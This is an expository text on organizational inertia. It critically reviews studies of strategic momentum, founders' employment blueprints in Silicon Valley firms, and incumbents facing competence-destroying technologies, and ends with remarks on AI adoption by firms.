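Kelly and Amburgey found momentum in all four kinds of strategic change by airlines. If their estimates are ordinary coefficients, each time an airline broadened what it carried, its rate of doing so again became almost 100 times as high. For the other three kinds of change, the rate became 8 to 18 times as high. Few managers could learn enough from one change to explain increases this large. A likelier reason is that some airlines went back and forth between strategies while most never changed. Airlines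 reported their loads monthly, so one that carried mail only in some seasons might have been counted as changing strategy several times.

Carmakers showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A firm that had moved 17 times was about twice as likely to move again as one that had never moved. When the position of the four largest producers was stable, which gave other firms less reason to move, the ratio rose to 4.3. Dobrev and colleagues took this to mean that experienced firms misread their market and repeated a familiar response when it was no longer useful. Momentum was weaker in larger firms and in firms with a broad range of engines.

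Beck and colleagues argue that momentum of this kind can be an illusion. Suppose half of all newspapers have a 40 percent chance of changing their format each year and the other half have a 5 percent chance, regardless of past changes. The average rate is 22.5 percent. But newspapers that have just changed come mostly from the half that changes more often, so 36 percent of them change again the next year. Among those that then go five years without a change, the rate is 21 percent, and after ten years it is 8 percent.

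In this example, the chance of another change jumps after a change and then fades, as it did among the Finnish newspapers, even though every newspaper's habits stay the same. The Finnish result may still reflect real momentum, but the same pattern could appear without it if the model doesn't account for lasting differences in how prone newspapers are to change.

Beck and colleagues also found the idea of momentum implausible. They expected each change to improve a part of the organization that wasn't working well, leaving less need to change it again. They tested this with four data sets. One consisted of a German bank's written personnel rules from 1970 to 1988, and another of a manufacturer's written quality rules from 1992 to 2000. The other two recorded when, between 1918 and 1938, Viennese newspapers changed their printer or the number of issues they published a week.

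In the standard model, previous changes appeared to make further ones more likely in all four data sets, and the effect was significant in two. When Beck and colleagues left out the rules and newspapers that had never changed, the estimates dropped. When they added fixed effects, all four estimates became negative and significant, so each change appeared to make the next less likely. They concluded that organizations refine their rules and routines and then leave them alone.

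But the fixed-effects method is biased in the opposite direction when the explanatory factor is the number of previous changes. Suppose every newspaper tosses a coin each year for three years and changes its printer on heads. Newspapers that changed exactly once were equally likely to do so in the first, second or third year. They changed in half of the years when they had no earlier change and, by definition, in none of the years after their change. Among newspapers that changed exactly twice, the rate falls from 75 percent in years with no earlier change to 60 percent in later years. In both groups a change seems to make another less likely, even though the tosses are independent.

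The fixed-effects model that Beck and colleagues used makes this kind of comparison, because it takes each newspaper's total number of changes as given and uses only their timing. The bias is strongest when each unit changes once or twice, and the 38 Viennese newspapers that changed their weekly number of issues did so 61 times in total, or about 1.6 times each. So the standard model exaggerates momentum and the fixed-effects model exaggerates refinement, and the true effect could be anywhere between the two estimates, including zero.

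Two of the four data sets also cover rules inside a single company. A bank can revise its rule on travel expenses many times without becoming more or less able to change its core technology. Evidence that individual rules become stable is therefore of little use in judging whether firms that have reorganized once are likely to do it again.

The studies of momentum also produced conflicting evidence on age. According to Theorem 2, older organizations should change less. Kelly and Amburgey found this for some kinds of change by airlines, but noted that core changes became more likely with age among Toronto's voluntary organizations and day care centers. Since these were still fairly new kinds of organization, they suggested testing both old and new kinds. In Beck and colleagues' fixed-effects models, older rules and newspapers were also more likely to change. However, a newspaper's age and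 its number of past changes can both only increase, so a model that overestimates how much past changes reduce the likelihood of further change may offset that error by overestimating how much age raises it.

### What a cleaner test would need

Measuring the harm done by changing would ideally require an event that made some organizations change and left similar ones alone, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The large regulatory shocks in these studies don't quite meet this standard. Airline deregulation applied to the whole industry at once, so there were no unaffected airlines for comparison. California's new rules allowed savings and loan associations to enter new markets but did not require it, so the associations that entered had chosen to.

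A law that applied only above a size threshold could help researchers test whether change itself raises failure rates. Suppose a government required every firm with 50 or more employees to adopt a new form of governance, and researchers followed 1,000 firms just above the threshold and 1,000 just below. If 80 of the first group and 50 of the second failed within a year, the 30 extra failures would be hard to attribute to anything but the law, because firms with 51 employees are otherwise much like firms with 48. The researchers would have to check that firms had not cut staff to escape the requirement.

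Even then, the estimate would combine the content effect of the new governance with the process effect of adopting it. To separate them, the researchers could compare the reorganized firms with firms founded under the new rules, which would have the new structure but would not have gone through the change. New firms have a liability of newness, so the comparison would become useful only after several years. The result would apply to changes imposed on a firm, whereas managers who choose to reorganize can wait until they have the cash and staff to do it, and may do their firms less harm.

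## Founding employment models and their persistence

A firm founded with a given structure avoids the disruption of adopting it later. If changing a firm's core is as dangerous as Hannan and Freeman thought, founders' early choices should matter for a long time, because most firms will keep them and the others will be harmed by dropping them. Sociologists call this lasting influence of founding conditions imprinting, an idea Stinchcombe introduced in *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reprinted 2000).

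### What new organizations take from their surroundings

Stinchcombe argued that founders can build organizations only with what their society offers at the time. His example was the building industry, where contractors rely on craftsmen who already know their trades. This requires fairly dense settlement, training by craft bodies rather than families, courts that enforce contracts, and workers who are free to change employers. Craft organization could not become common until these conditions existed, and agrarian societies usually lack them.

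Building firms are still organized by craft, partly because this form suits the industry's problems and partly because of tradition and vested interests. Stinchcombe also allowed that an old form may last because nothing better competes with it. Of these reasons, only tradition and vested interests amount to inertia. If craft organization is still the best way to build, a contractor founded today would choose it too, so the form's survival is not evidence that organizations resist change.

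According to *Imprinting* in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, considerable historical evidence shows that organizations founded in the same period and region are unusually alike. This fits Stinchcombe's argument, but firms founded in the same period also tend to be in the same industries, which may explain part of the likeness. Later researchers use a stricter definition of imprinting, in which an organization takes on features during a short period when it is especially open to influence and keeps them after conditions change. Some study what organizations take from their founders as well as from society.

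### Five blueprints in Silicon Valley

James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied founders' influence in the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in California. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes the sample. In 1994 they listed 676 firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. Each had at least ten employees and, with some exceptions, was no more than ten years old. They wrote to 250 of these firms and added others over the next year. Of the 376 approached, 173 took part. The typical firm was six years old.

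Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when starting it. They asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present. The answers differed along three dimensions:

- Attachment, or why employees would stay. Founders counted on a family-like bond with the company (the researchers called this love), on interesting work, or on money.
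- Selection, or whom to hire. Some founders wanted skills for an immediate task, some wanted long-term potential, and some wanted people who would fit the culture.
- Coordination and control. Founders relied on peers and a shared culture, on professional standards, on formal procedures, or on their own direct oversight.

These options allow 36 combinations, but many founders' answers fell into five of them. The table shows how many founders and chief executives described each, among the 156 firms in a follow-up study, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006).

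| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Founders | Of these, firms whose chief executive described the same type | All chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 | 37 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal | 8 | 5 | 26 |
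| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| None of these | | | | 70 | 48 | 71 |

Baron and his coauthors thought that the five blueprints were common partly because people already knew them from elsewhere. The star model resembles academic science, where many medical technology firms recruited. The commitment model drew on the legend of Hewlett-Packard, and engineers had learned the engineering model in their professional training. So even founders who chose freely chose from the models they found around them, much as Stinchcombe had argued.

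A blueprint covers authority and the terms of exchange with members, which together are the second of the four core features. Replacing it is therefore much more clearly a core change than, say, a shift in a carmaker's range of engines.

The table makes the typology look tidier than it is, because 70 of the 156 founders fitted none of the five types. Engineering, the largest category, may also be overcounted. When an answer was ambiguous, coders defaulted to work, skills and control by peers, which together make up the engineering model, so some founders counted there may have had no clear plan.

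### How often firms changed their blueprint

In 94 of the 156 firms, or 60 percent, the chief executive described the same type as the founder had. The main shift was toward bureaucracy, which grew from 8 firms to 26. Of the firms that became bureaucracies, twelve had started on the engineering model and eight had started with no recognizable type. None of the commitment firms became bureaucracies.

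About half the firms had changed on at least one of the three dimensions. The difference probably comes from firms that moved from one unclassified combination to another.

Blueprints changed more often in firms whose leader had changed. In the 2001 study, 57 percent of firms still run by a founder had kept the same blueprint on all three dimensions, compared with 23 percent of firms under another chief executive. Part of this gap may come from the method, because in firms with a new chief executive two people described the blueprint, and they may have used different words for the same arrangement.

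Whether a rate of change like this counts as strong inertia depends on how fast the environment was changing, and the Stanford researchers did not measure that.

### Staff turnover

Baron and colleagues suspected that changing a blueprint harms firms by driving people out. They had usable data on blueprints and turnover for 93 firms from 1991 to 1995. The average firm lost about 13 percent of its staff a year.

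They modeled the square root of the turnover rate, which was 2.594 for a firm that had changed nothing and rose by 0.660 with each dimension that had changed. They reported that a change on all three dimensions raised turnover by 3.9 points, which is the square of 3 × 0.660. But the prediction for each firm has to be squared before one is subtracted from the other:

$$(2.594 + 3 \times 0.660)^2 - 2.594^2 \approx 20.9 - 6.7 = 14.2$$

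Their estimate therefore implies an effect of about 14 percentage points, more than three times what they reported. The estimate hardly shrank when they controlled for the founder's blueprint and the firm's age, size, industry, financing and leadership changes.

At an annual turnover rate of 13 percent, 57 percent of a group of employees are still there after four years, compared with just under 30 percent at a rate of 26 percent.

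Most of the people who left seem to have been long-serving employees. For each dimension of the employment model that had changed, the share of staff with five or more years at the firm was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had arrived in the last six months was about 5 points higher. These differences held after controlling for recent turnover and the firm's age and size. They suggest that change alienated people who had joined under the old terms, though the researchers measured employees' tenure at each firm only once.

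Turnover also depended on which models a firm moved between. Firms lost more staff if they abandoned the star or commitment model for an unclassified one. Moving to bureaucracy also raised turnover, although firms that had been bureaucracies all along had some of the lowest rates. The founder of one bureaucratic firm wrote an employee handbook in her first year because she expected the firm to grow. Baron and colleagues speculated that founders like her hired people suited to a larger company, so nobody had to adjust later.

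Some of the most striking contrasts, however, each depend on a single firm. Among firms with turnover data, only one moved from the star model to bureaucracy, one from bureaucracy to engineering, and one from an unclassified model to autocracy. The researchers' standard errors are unreliable when one firm supplies all the data on a category, so the very small p-values for these moves mean little.

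Among the 54 firms with the necessary data, higher turnover was associated with slower revenue growth. For a firm otherwise predicted to have revenue of about $16 million two years later, ten extra percentage points of annual turnover lowered the prediction by about $3 million. But with turnover held constant, changing the blueprint was associated with higher revenue, though the association was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, it would roughly cancel the loss from turnover for a firm that had changed on all three dimensions. The evidence that changing the blueprint increases turnover is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced these firms' revenue overall.

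### Failure and market value

Hannan, Baron and their new coauthors followed the firms until June 2001. They counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, disappeared without a trace, or was sold in what press reports and analysts described as a failure. Of the 154 firms in this analysis, 28 failed, a failure rate of about 4 percent a year.

Changing the blueprint roughly tripled a firm's death rate, to an estimated 3.3 times the usual rate for firms that had not also hired an outsider as chief executive and 3.1 times for firms that had. These estimates are imprecise because few firms failed. For firms that changed only the blueprint, the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 9 times the usual rate.

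Hiring an outsider without changing the blueprint appeared to make no difference (an estimated 0.9 times the usual rate). The researchers concluded that changing the blueprint is more destabilizing than changing the leader. But only 18 firms had done this, which is too few to show that new leaders are harmless. The data are consistent with anything from about a sixth of the usual rate to nearly five times that rate.

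The researchers also expected that changing its blueprint would make a firm less likely to go public. They found no such effect, though going public was usually what made early employees rich in Silicon Valley.

Among the 42 firms that did go public during the study, the market value of those that had changed their blueprint (and had not hired an outsider) grew about 5 percent a month more slowly. The researchers compounded this over three years and calculated that a stable firm would end up worth 5.8 times as much as one that had changed. Their model implies a smaller gap. In it, each month's value depends on the previous month's with a coefficient of 0.98 rather than 1, so differences between firms shrink slightly every month. After 36 months the gap in the logarithm of value is

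$$0.05 \times \frac{1 - 0.98^{36}}{1 - 0.98} \approx 1.29$$

which makes the stable firm worth about 3.6 times as much. That is still a very large effect to attribute to employment terms.

Unlike the turnover study, this one measured blueprint changes before the outcomes, so failure cannot have caused them. The changes may still have been a symptom of trouble that later led to failure. Hannan and colleagues looked for signs of this, but apart from industry, revenue and age, which their models already included, they found nothing that predicted which firms would change. They also argued that if changed firms had been weaker all along, investors would have valued them lower on the first day of trading, and there was no such difference. However, a weakness that only came to light after the shares were sold would produce the same pattern.

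The study also could not detect harm that came quickly, because a firm that changed its blueprint in its second year and closed in its third never entered the sample. The extra failures were among firms that had already survived their change, sometimes by years. Harm from the process of changing should fade, so these failures look more like the result of a worse arrangement or an older problem. Yet the researchers found almost no reliable evidence that particular moves helped or hurt. They also could not check whether the danger faded, because they did not know when each firm had changed.

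### Founders' choices and their circumstances

Burton (2001) asked in *The company they keep* why founders start firms on different models. The answer matters for interpreting these results, because if circumstances dictate the model, differences in performance may be due to those circumstances.

Industry had some influence on which employment model a firm started with. About 42 percent of the firms in medical technology and research started on the star model, compared with under 2 percent of the rest. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (Hannan, Burton and Baron 1996) found that founders' employment models also fitted their business strategies well at the start. The fit later deteriorated because firms' employment models changed.

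But all the firms operated in one region, in related industries and in the same decade, and their founders still chose different blueprints, so broad social conditions of the kind Stinchcombe had in mind cannot account for the differences. The founder's blueprint also had lasting effects. It predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had years later, whereas the current chief executive's blueprint did not. This is some evidence that founders were not simply adjusting their memories to match the present, because then the chief executives' answers should have predicted the present better. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan 1996), an earlier study of 100 of the firms, also examined how founders' models shaped the later development of personnel management.

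The evidence for ranking the blueprints is weaker. None of the eleven firms founded on the commitment model failed, and they went public at about three times the rate of firms founded on the engineering model. But if each had had the sample's average 18 percent chance of failing, the chance of all eleven surviving would still have been about one in nine. Blueprints were also not assigned at random, and founders who could inspire devotion may have been better at raising money or choosing products. The researchers controlled for industry, revenue and venture capital, but not for the founders' ability.

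Change may have looked unusually harmful in Silicon Valley in the 1990s because skilled staff could easily find another job. In a town with one large employer, people who disliked the changes might have stayed and complained, and the firm would have kept their skills.

### When founders leave

If founders leave a lasting mark on an organization, their departure may remove what sustains it. In *Survival beyond succession?*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) studied this in 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 had ceased publication by the end of the period. Founding editors left in 256 cases and founding publishers in 241.

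Editors chose a magazine's content and tone, while publishers handled its money and printing, so Haveman and Khaire expected editors to be harder to replace. A magazine's death rate rose by about 74 percent after a founding editor left and by about 42 percent after a founding publisher left, though the second increase was not statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to show that losing a founding editor was worse than losing a founding publisher.

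They also expected the loss of a founding editor to do the most harm at magazines with a cause. They counted words associated with ideology and zeal in the opening statements of 120 magazines, then rated each type of magazine. Religious and social reform magazines scored high, women's, children's and political ones were in the middle, and scientific, literary, medical, agricultural and general ones scored low. Losing the founding editor did more harm where the ideology was stronger. The paper's results table labels 1 as the high end of the scale, which would reverse the finding. The label is probably a mistake, because higher scores consistently mean stronger ideology in the text, and magazines with higher scores were more likely to have a sponsor such as a church.

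Magazines sponsored by a church, college or learned society died at about two thirds the rate of others. The evidence that a sponsor softened the loss of a founding editor was weak and limited to strongly ideological magazines.

An editor may also have left because the magazine was failing. Haveman and Khaire lacked reliable circulation figures for many of the magazines, so they could not rule this out.

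The Stanford results suggest that a founder's departure matters less than whether the firm keeps the founder's employment blueprint. Staff turnover was higher in years when the chief executive changed, but the difference mostly disappeared once Baron and colleagues accounted for blueprint changes. Among firms that changed blueprints, turnover was somewhat higher if the first chief executive was still in charge, though this could be chance. Hannan and colleagues suggested that employees feel more betrayed when the person who made the original promises breaks them.

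A summary for general readers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007) reported that an outside chief executive temporarily slowed a firm's stock price growth. The abstract of the 2006 paper also mentions slower growth, but the paper's main estimate for firms that changed only their leader is a difference of about 1 percent a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Do imprints fade?

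Two in five Stanford firms had changed to a different employment model within roughly their first decade, so a founder's blueprint often does not last. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips spent time inside a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Their paper, *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, describes imprints as layers that keep developing after the founding phase.

Imprints may also fade from one generation of firms to the next. *Imprinting through inheritance* traces family trees of firms through two eras with different values and conditions. The era strongly influenced how entrepreneurial the first generation of firms was, but it had no direct influence on later generations, which resembled the generation before them. So a founding era may affect firms long afterward, but only through the firms in between, and its influence may end if one generation does not resemble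 its parent firms.

### What would count as a new blueprint in AI-based start-ups

The Stanford method suggests that start-ups relying heavily on AI would have a new blueprint only if their founders' answers about attachment, selection and control clustered in a combination outside the five, and the firms kept that combination as they grew. High revenue with few employees would not be enough to establish one.

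Some of the old categories apply fairly easily to AI systems, since a founder has to choose the systems and control what they do. A founder who picks systems for one task and checks their work personally is close to the autocracy model, and one who relies on written rules and approval steps is close to bureaucracy. But attachment has no obvious equivalent, because an AI system will not leave for a better offer from a rival. Attachment would matter only for the people who remain.

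The Stanford sample's minimum of ten employees would also have excluded the most extreme cases, such as a company in which four people direct a large number of AI agents. Anyone repeating the project would need a different measure of size.

Changing the blueprint might also do less damage through turnover in a firm with few employees, since it has fewer people to lose. But if one of the four employees leaves, turnover is 25 percent, and that person may be the only one who knows why the agents have the permissions they do.

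## Incumbent firms facing technology that destroys their skills

The Silicon Valley firms that kept their founding blueprint failed less often than those that changed it. But keeping a blueprint can be dangerous when a new technology makes it obsolete. An established firm can then take the risk of reorganizing or carry on with skills that customers no longer want. A start-up can organize around the new technology from its first day.

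Inertia can therefore help a firm survive in stable times and kill it later. Suppose 5 percent of inert firms and 10 percent of flexible ones die in a normal year, and each technological shock kills a further 40 percent of the inert firms and 15 percent of the flexible ones. If there are 1,000 firms of each kind and one shock in ten years, about 359 inert and 296 flexible firms survive the decade. With two shocks, about 216 inert and 252 flexible firms survive. In this example, inertia is an advantage only if shocks are more than about six and a half years apart on average.

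### Competence-enhancing and competence-destroying change

In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson asked which technological changes hurt established firms. They studied American cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers from each industry's beginning to 1980. They looked for discontinuities, advances so large that firms using the older technology could not keep up by increasing scale or efficiency or by improving design.

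A discontinuity is competence-enhancing if it builds on what existing firms know, and competence-destroying if it requires skills and knowledge they lack, so that much of their expertise becomes obsolete. In cement, for example, the rotary kiln began replacing the vertical kiln in the 1890s, and experience with vertical kilns was of little use in running a rotary one.

Tushman and Anderson found that new firms usually introduced competence-destroying technologies, while existing firms usually introduced competence-enhancing ones. Industries became more turbulent after competence-destroying changes and less turbulent after competence-enhancing ones. In both cases, the firms that adopted the technology first grew faster than the others.

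These findings come from a few discontinuities in three industries. They also depend on the researchers' judgment of which skills had become obsolete, and that judgment is easier to make once everyone knows which firms declined. A new firm that introduces a technology may also not end up selling most of it.

A technology can also destroy one industry's skills and leave another's intact. Jet engines made much of piston-engine makers' expertise obsolete, but airlines still needed to know how to schedule flights and sell tickets.

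### Architectural innovation in photolithography

Some apparently minor innovations have hurt established firms badly. In the mid-1970s, Xerox faced competitors whose copiers were much smaller and more reliable than its own. These copiers required little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technologies, but it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time.

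Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explained such cases by distinguishing component knowledge from architectural knowledge. A maker of ceiling fans has component knowledge of blades and motors, and architectural knowledge of how they work together. For this firm, better blades are an incremental innovation and central air conditioning is a radical one. A portable fan uses much the same parts as a ceiling fan, but its small size and its position in the room change how the parts affect one another. They called this an architectural innovation because it makes the firm's architectural knowledge obsolete while its component knowledge remains useful.

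Their explanation of why firms miss such changes resembles Hannan and Freeman's account of routines. Once an industry settles on a standard design, firms stop experimenting with other arrangements and improve the parts. The fan company sets up a motor group and a blade group, which meet weekly to discuss the interactions that matter in a ceiling fan. Engineers learn which information they can ignore and which solutions to try first. These habits save time while the design stays the same, and nobody needs to remember why the groups discuss those interactions. When the interactions between the parts change, the two groups keep meeting and may not notice that they are discussing the wrong problem.

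Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer so that light can transfer the pattern. They interviewed more than a hundred people and collected sales and development costs for every product development project between 1962 and 1986. They identified four waves of architectural innovation in that period, though the core technologies changed little. The table shows the leading firm's share of sales in each generation of equipment, and how the previous generation's leader did.

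| Generation | Leading firm | Its share of sales | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt | 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon | 67% | Cobilt: none listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | Canon: 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | Perkin-Elmer: 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | GCA: 12% |

(Shares are of cumulative sales from 1962 to 1986, adjusted for inflation.)

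The most detailed case is Kasper Instruments, which in 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners. These machines press the mask against the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner holds the mask a tiny distance away, so the mechanism that sets the gap has to be very accurate and work closely with the rest of the machine. Kasper slightly modified the gap mechanism from its contact aligner and sold the result as an extension of its product line. Customers rarely used it in proximity mode.

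When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their wafer processing, which had been the main source of trouble with its older machines. It then examined Canon's competing machine by the criteria it used for its own contact aligners and concluded that Canon had copied Kasper. The evaluators did not notice the redesigned gap mechanism because they did not consider it important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

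GCA, the leader in first-generation steppers (which expose a wafer one section at a time), likewise began by calling Nikon's machine a copy. Even after it recognized the threat, it struggled to respond, because it organized its engineers by component and few were responsible for how the components interacted. This is evidence for structural inertia in particular, since GCA's engineers were good at improving components but the company's organization kept them from understanding the machine as a whole.

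However, Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of what they were looking for, so it cannot show how common such failures are. Kasper also had problems with its automatic alignment system and its factory, and changed its top management several times. Leadership changed hands even without a new architecture. Kulicke and Soffa, which introduced the first commercially successful aligner in 1965, held nearly all of a very small market for nine years before Cobilt and Kasper took its place with contact aligners of their own. If leaders in this industry often lost their position anyway, architectural innovation explains less of the turnover than the table suggests.

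The generations also overlapped. Perkin-Elmer launched its scanning aligner in 1974, before Canon's proximity aligner was in general use, so Canon's smaller share of scanners was not a case of an established leader losing its lead.

### Did disk-drive makers miss new markets?

Clayton Christensen, a business scholar at Harvard, offered a different explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), based largely on the disk-drive industry. Disk drives shrank from 14 inches to 8, 5.25 and 3.5. Each smaller drive was at first worse on measures existing customers cared about, such as capacity, but suited a new kind of computer. Established firms were good at difficult technical improvements that their customers wanted, but start-ups usually led the move to smaller drives.

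Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, had prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in the mid-1980s. Its desktop customers showed little interest, and Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a start-up, then sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. On Christensen's account, Seagate had the necessary skills but invested in what its best customers wanted. In Hannan and Freeman's terms, the inertia was in its marketing strategy rather than its technology.

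King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, tested whether experience in old markets makes managers inflexible, using data on 174 organizations, nearly every maker of rigid disk drives between 1976 and 1995. Experienced firms should gain more from entering a new market whether or not this is true. They should be less likely to enter if experience has made their managers inflexible, and more likely to enter if managers recognize what their firm is good at.

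The second prediction was right. Firms with more experience in existing markets were more likely to enter the next one, and they gained more sales when they did. King and Tucci inferred that managers entered to get this benefit. They corrected statistically for the possibility that the firms that entered would have sold more anyway.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. King and Tucci were mostly comparing existing makers with one another, because a start-up whose first product was an 8-inch drive had no earlier years in which it could have entered the 8-inch market. Their finding implies that experienced makers adapted more readily than inexperienced ones, but it does not show that experienced makers moved as fast as start-ups. It is strong evidence against the idea that experience itself makes firms less willing to enter new markets.

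Incumbents may also have good reasons to wait. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) models three influences on when disk-drive makers adopted a new product. Incumbents have a reason to delay because the new product takes sales from their old ones (cannibalization), and a reason to hurry because they want to enter before competitors (preemption). Cost differences between incumbents and entrants can work in either direction.

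Suppose a new drive would earn any firm that makes it $6 million a year, $4 million of it taken from sales of the old drive. A start-up gains the full $6 million by making the new drive. An incumbent that sells all the old drives gains only $2 million, as long as nobody else makes the new one. But if a start-up is going to make it regardless, the incumbent loses the $4 million either way and has much more reason to make the new drive itself.

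Igami (2017) estimated that cannibalization explained at least 57 percent of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants, even though incumbents had lower costs and strong reasons to innovate before rivals did. This delay counts as inertia by Hannan and Freeman's definition, which concerns only how fast firms change. But it has nothing to do with reproducible routines, and even a perfectly flexible firm would wait if it had an old product to protect.

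A broader check found that few of Christensen's own examples fit his theory. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King, King and Tucci's first author, and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 cases from Christensen's books. They looked for four elements of the theory: incumbents were improving their products, the improvements had overshot what customers needed, the incumbents could have responded to the new technology, and they failed because they did not. Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four. Expert opinion about past events is imperfect evidence, but the result suggests that industries where established firms could have responded but did not are much rarer than the theory's popularity implies.

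### Assets that protect incumbents

An established firm can lose its technical advantage and still keep its customers. A firm also needs complementary assets, such as factories, distribution, a brand or a repair service, to earn money from a product. These assets are generic if any firm can buy or rent them, like ordinary warehouse space, and specialized if they are useful mainly with a particular kind of product and hard for others to obtain.

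*Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the typesetter industry from 1886 to 1990 to find out why incumbents sometimes survive radical change. The industry went from casting type in hot metal to setting it photographically, then digitally. Established makers invested in each new generation and often produced inferior machines, but sometimes kept their markets anyway. They had sales and service networks that printers relied on and proprietary typeface libraries that publishers wanted to keep using, and a start-up would need longer to build either of these than to build a better machine.

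According to *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005), this pattern extends to other industries. Incumbents' performance fell when firms could sell a competence-destroying technology using generic assets, but improved when they needed specialized assets. Such a technology can make an established industry more profitable because newcomers who have mastered it still need the old firms to bring it to market.

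A technology can also make a firm's complementary assets obsolete while leaving its skills intact. When cable and satellite television spread in the 1970s and 1980s, American broadcasters such as NBC and CBS still knew how to produce and schedule programs, but their networks were no longer the only way to deliver television to people's homes.

A typesetting company with a valuable font library could take years to reorganize and still survive. Without the library, the same delay might have put it out of business. Studies that compare the death rates of fast-changing and slow-changing firms without measuring such assets will mix the effect of speed with the effect of owning something competitors need.

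### Investing in the technology without changing the routines

The typesetter makers, Kasper and GCA all invested in the technologies that hurt them, so refusal to invest cannot explain their problems. In a 2005 study of newspapers responding to the internet, Clark Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity from routine rigidity. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, which summarizes a later replication, describes resource rigidity as a failure to change what an organization invests in, and routine rigidity as a failure to change the processes that use the investment.

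Gilbert found that newspapers that saw the internet as a threat quickly found money for it. But the same fear led managers to tighten control, experiment less and concentrate on what they already had, so their websites largely reproduced the printed paper. Newspapers did better at developing new products when they put the online business in a separate unit.

Polaroid, which made instant cameras and film, also invested in a new technology without achieving commercial success. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) describes how the company worked on digital imaging from the 1980s and had a high-resolution camera prototype by 1992, but did not bring the camera to market until 1996, when it faced many competitors. Senior managers believed that Polaroid made its money by selling film, that cameras served to create demand for it, and that customers would always want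 a physical print. A digital camera that used no film did not fit these beliefs.

Tripsas and Gavetti therefore attributed part of Polaroid's inertia to its managers' ideas about how the company earned money. Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theory barely covers such beliefs, except that it describes members coming to take an organization's purposes for granted. Replacing Polaroid's managers might have changed their beliefs quickly, but replacing GCA's managers would have done little to change its engineering departments.

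Kodak's records contradict its reputation as the best-known example of a company that ignored digital photography. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined organizational charts, executives' speeches, technical reports and financial filings from the half century before its bankruptcy and found limited evidence of inertia. Kodak spent heavily on research for decades, sold several digital products and bought firms with promising imaging technologies. From the 1980s it also ran separate business units for digital technology, an approach that Gilbert's results broadly support, and incubated start-ups.

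Kodak's bankruptcy has at least two explanations other than inertia. Its many changes may have harmed it, as Hannan and Freeman would expect of a firm that keeps reorganizing. Or digital photography may have offered no equivalent to film's profits, in which case no reorganization could have saved a company of that size in that business. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does show that an incumbent's failure after a technological shift is poor evidence that the incumbent failed to change. Many accounts of inertia rely on that inference.

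### Is AI destroying the skills of established firms?

AI can affect an industry in any of these ways. For a law firm, it might be competence-enhancing if experienced lawyers get more out of it than beginners do, and competence-destroying if clients can get equally good contracts from a firm with hardly any lawyers. It might be architectural for an insurer that uses it to assess claims in minutes instead of days. The insurer still needs assessors, fraud investigators and a payments office, but the investigators used to work at the same time as the assessors, and now every payment has to wait for them. An insurer that treats the AI as a faster assessor and changes nothing else is making Kasper's mistake.

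The most detailed evidence on firm age comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found a J-curve, in which firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first and did better later. The early loss of productivity was about 1.3 percentage points in a simple comparison and about 60 points after correcting for the fact that firms choose whether to adopt. The second estimate is so much larger that its exact size deserves little weight.

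Older firms had most of the losses. Among older establishments, about a third of the loss was associated with giving up structured management practices, such as monitoring performance indicators. This resembles the process effect in inertia theory. These firms had adopted the technology and dropped some of their old practices, which fits poorly with the idea that old firms suffer because they refuse to change.

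A temporary drop in productivity can put a firm with thin margins out of business. A factory with annual sales of $100 million and costs of $92 million makes a profit of $8 million. If its output falls by 10 percent and its costs stay the same, it loses $2 million a year until productivity recovers.

McElheran and colleagues also found that firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time, provided that they survived. Closures could offset much of this growth. If 20 of every 100 adopters closed and the other 80 grew by 5 percent a year for five years, their combined output would be only about 2 percent higher than at the start. The study covers industrial uses of AI before the spread of chatbots and AI agents, so its estimates may not apply to office work or to current systems.

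More recent figures show AI adoption spreading faster than its effect on profit. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

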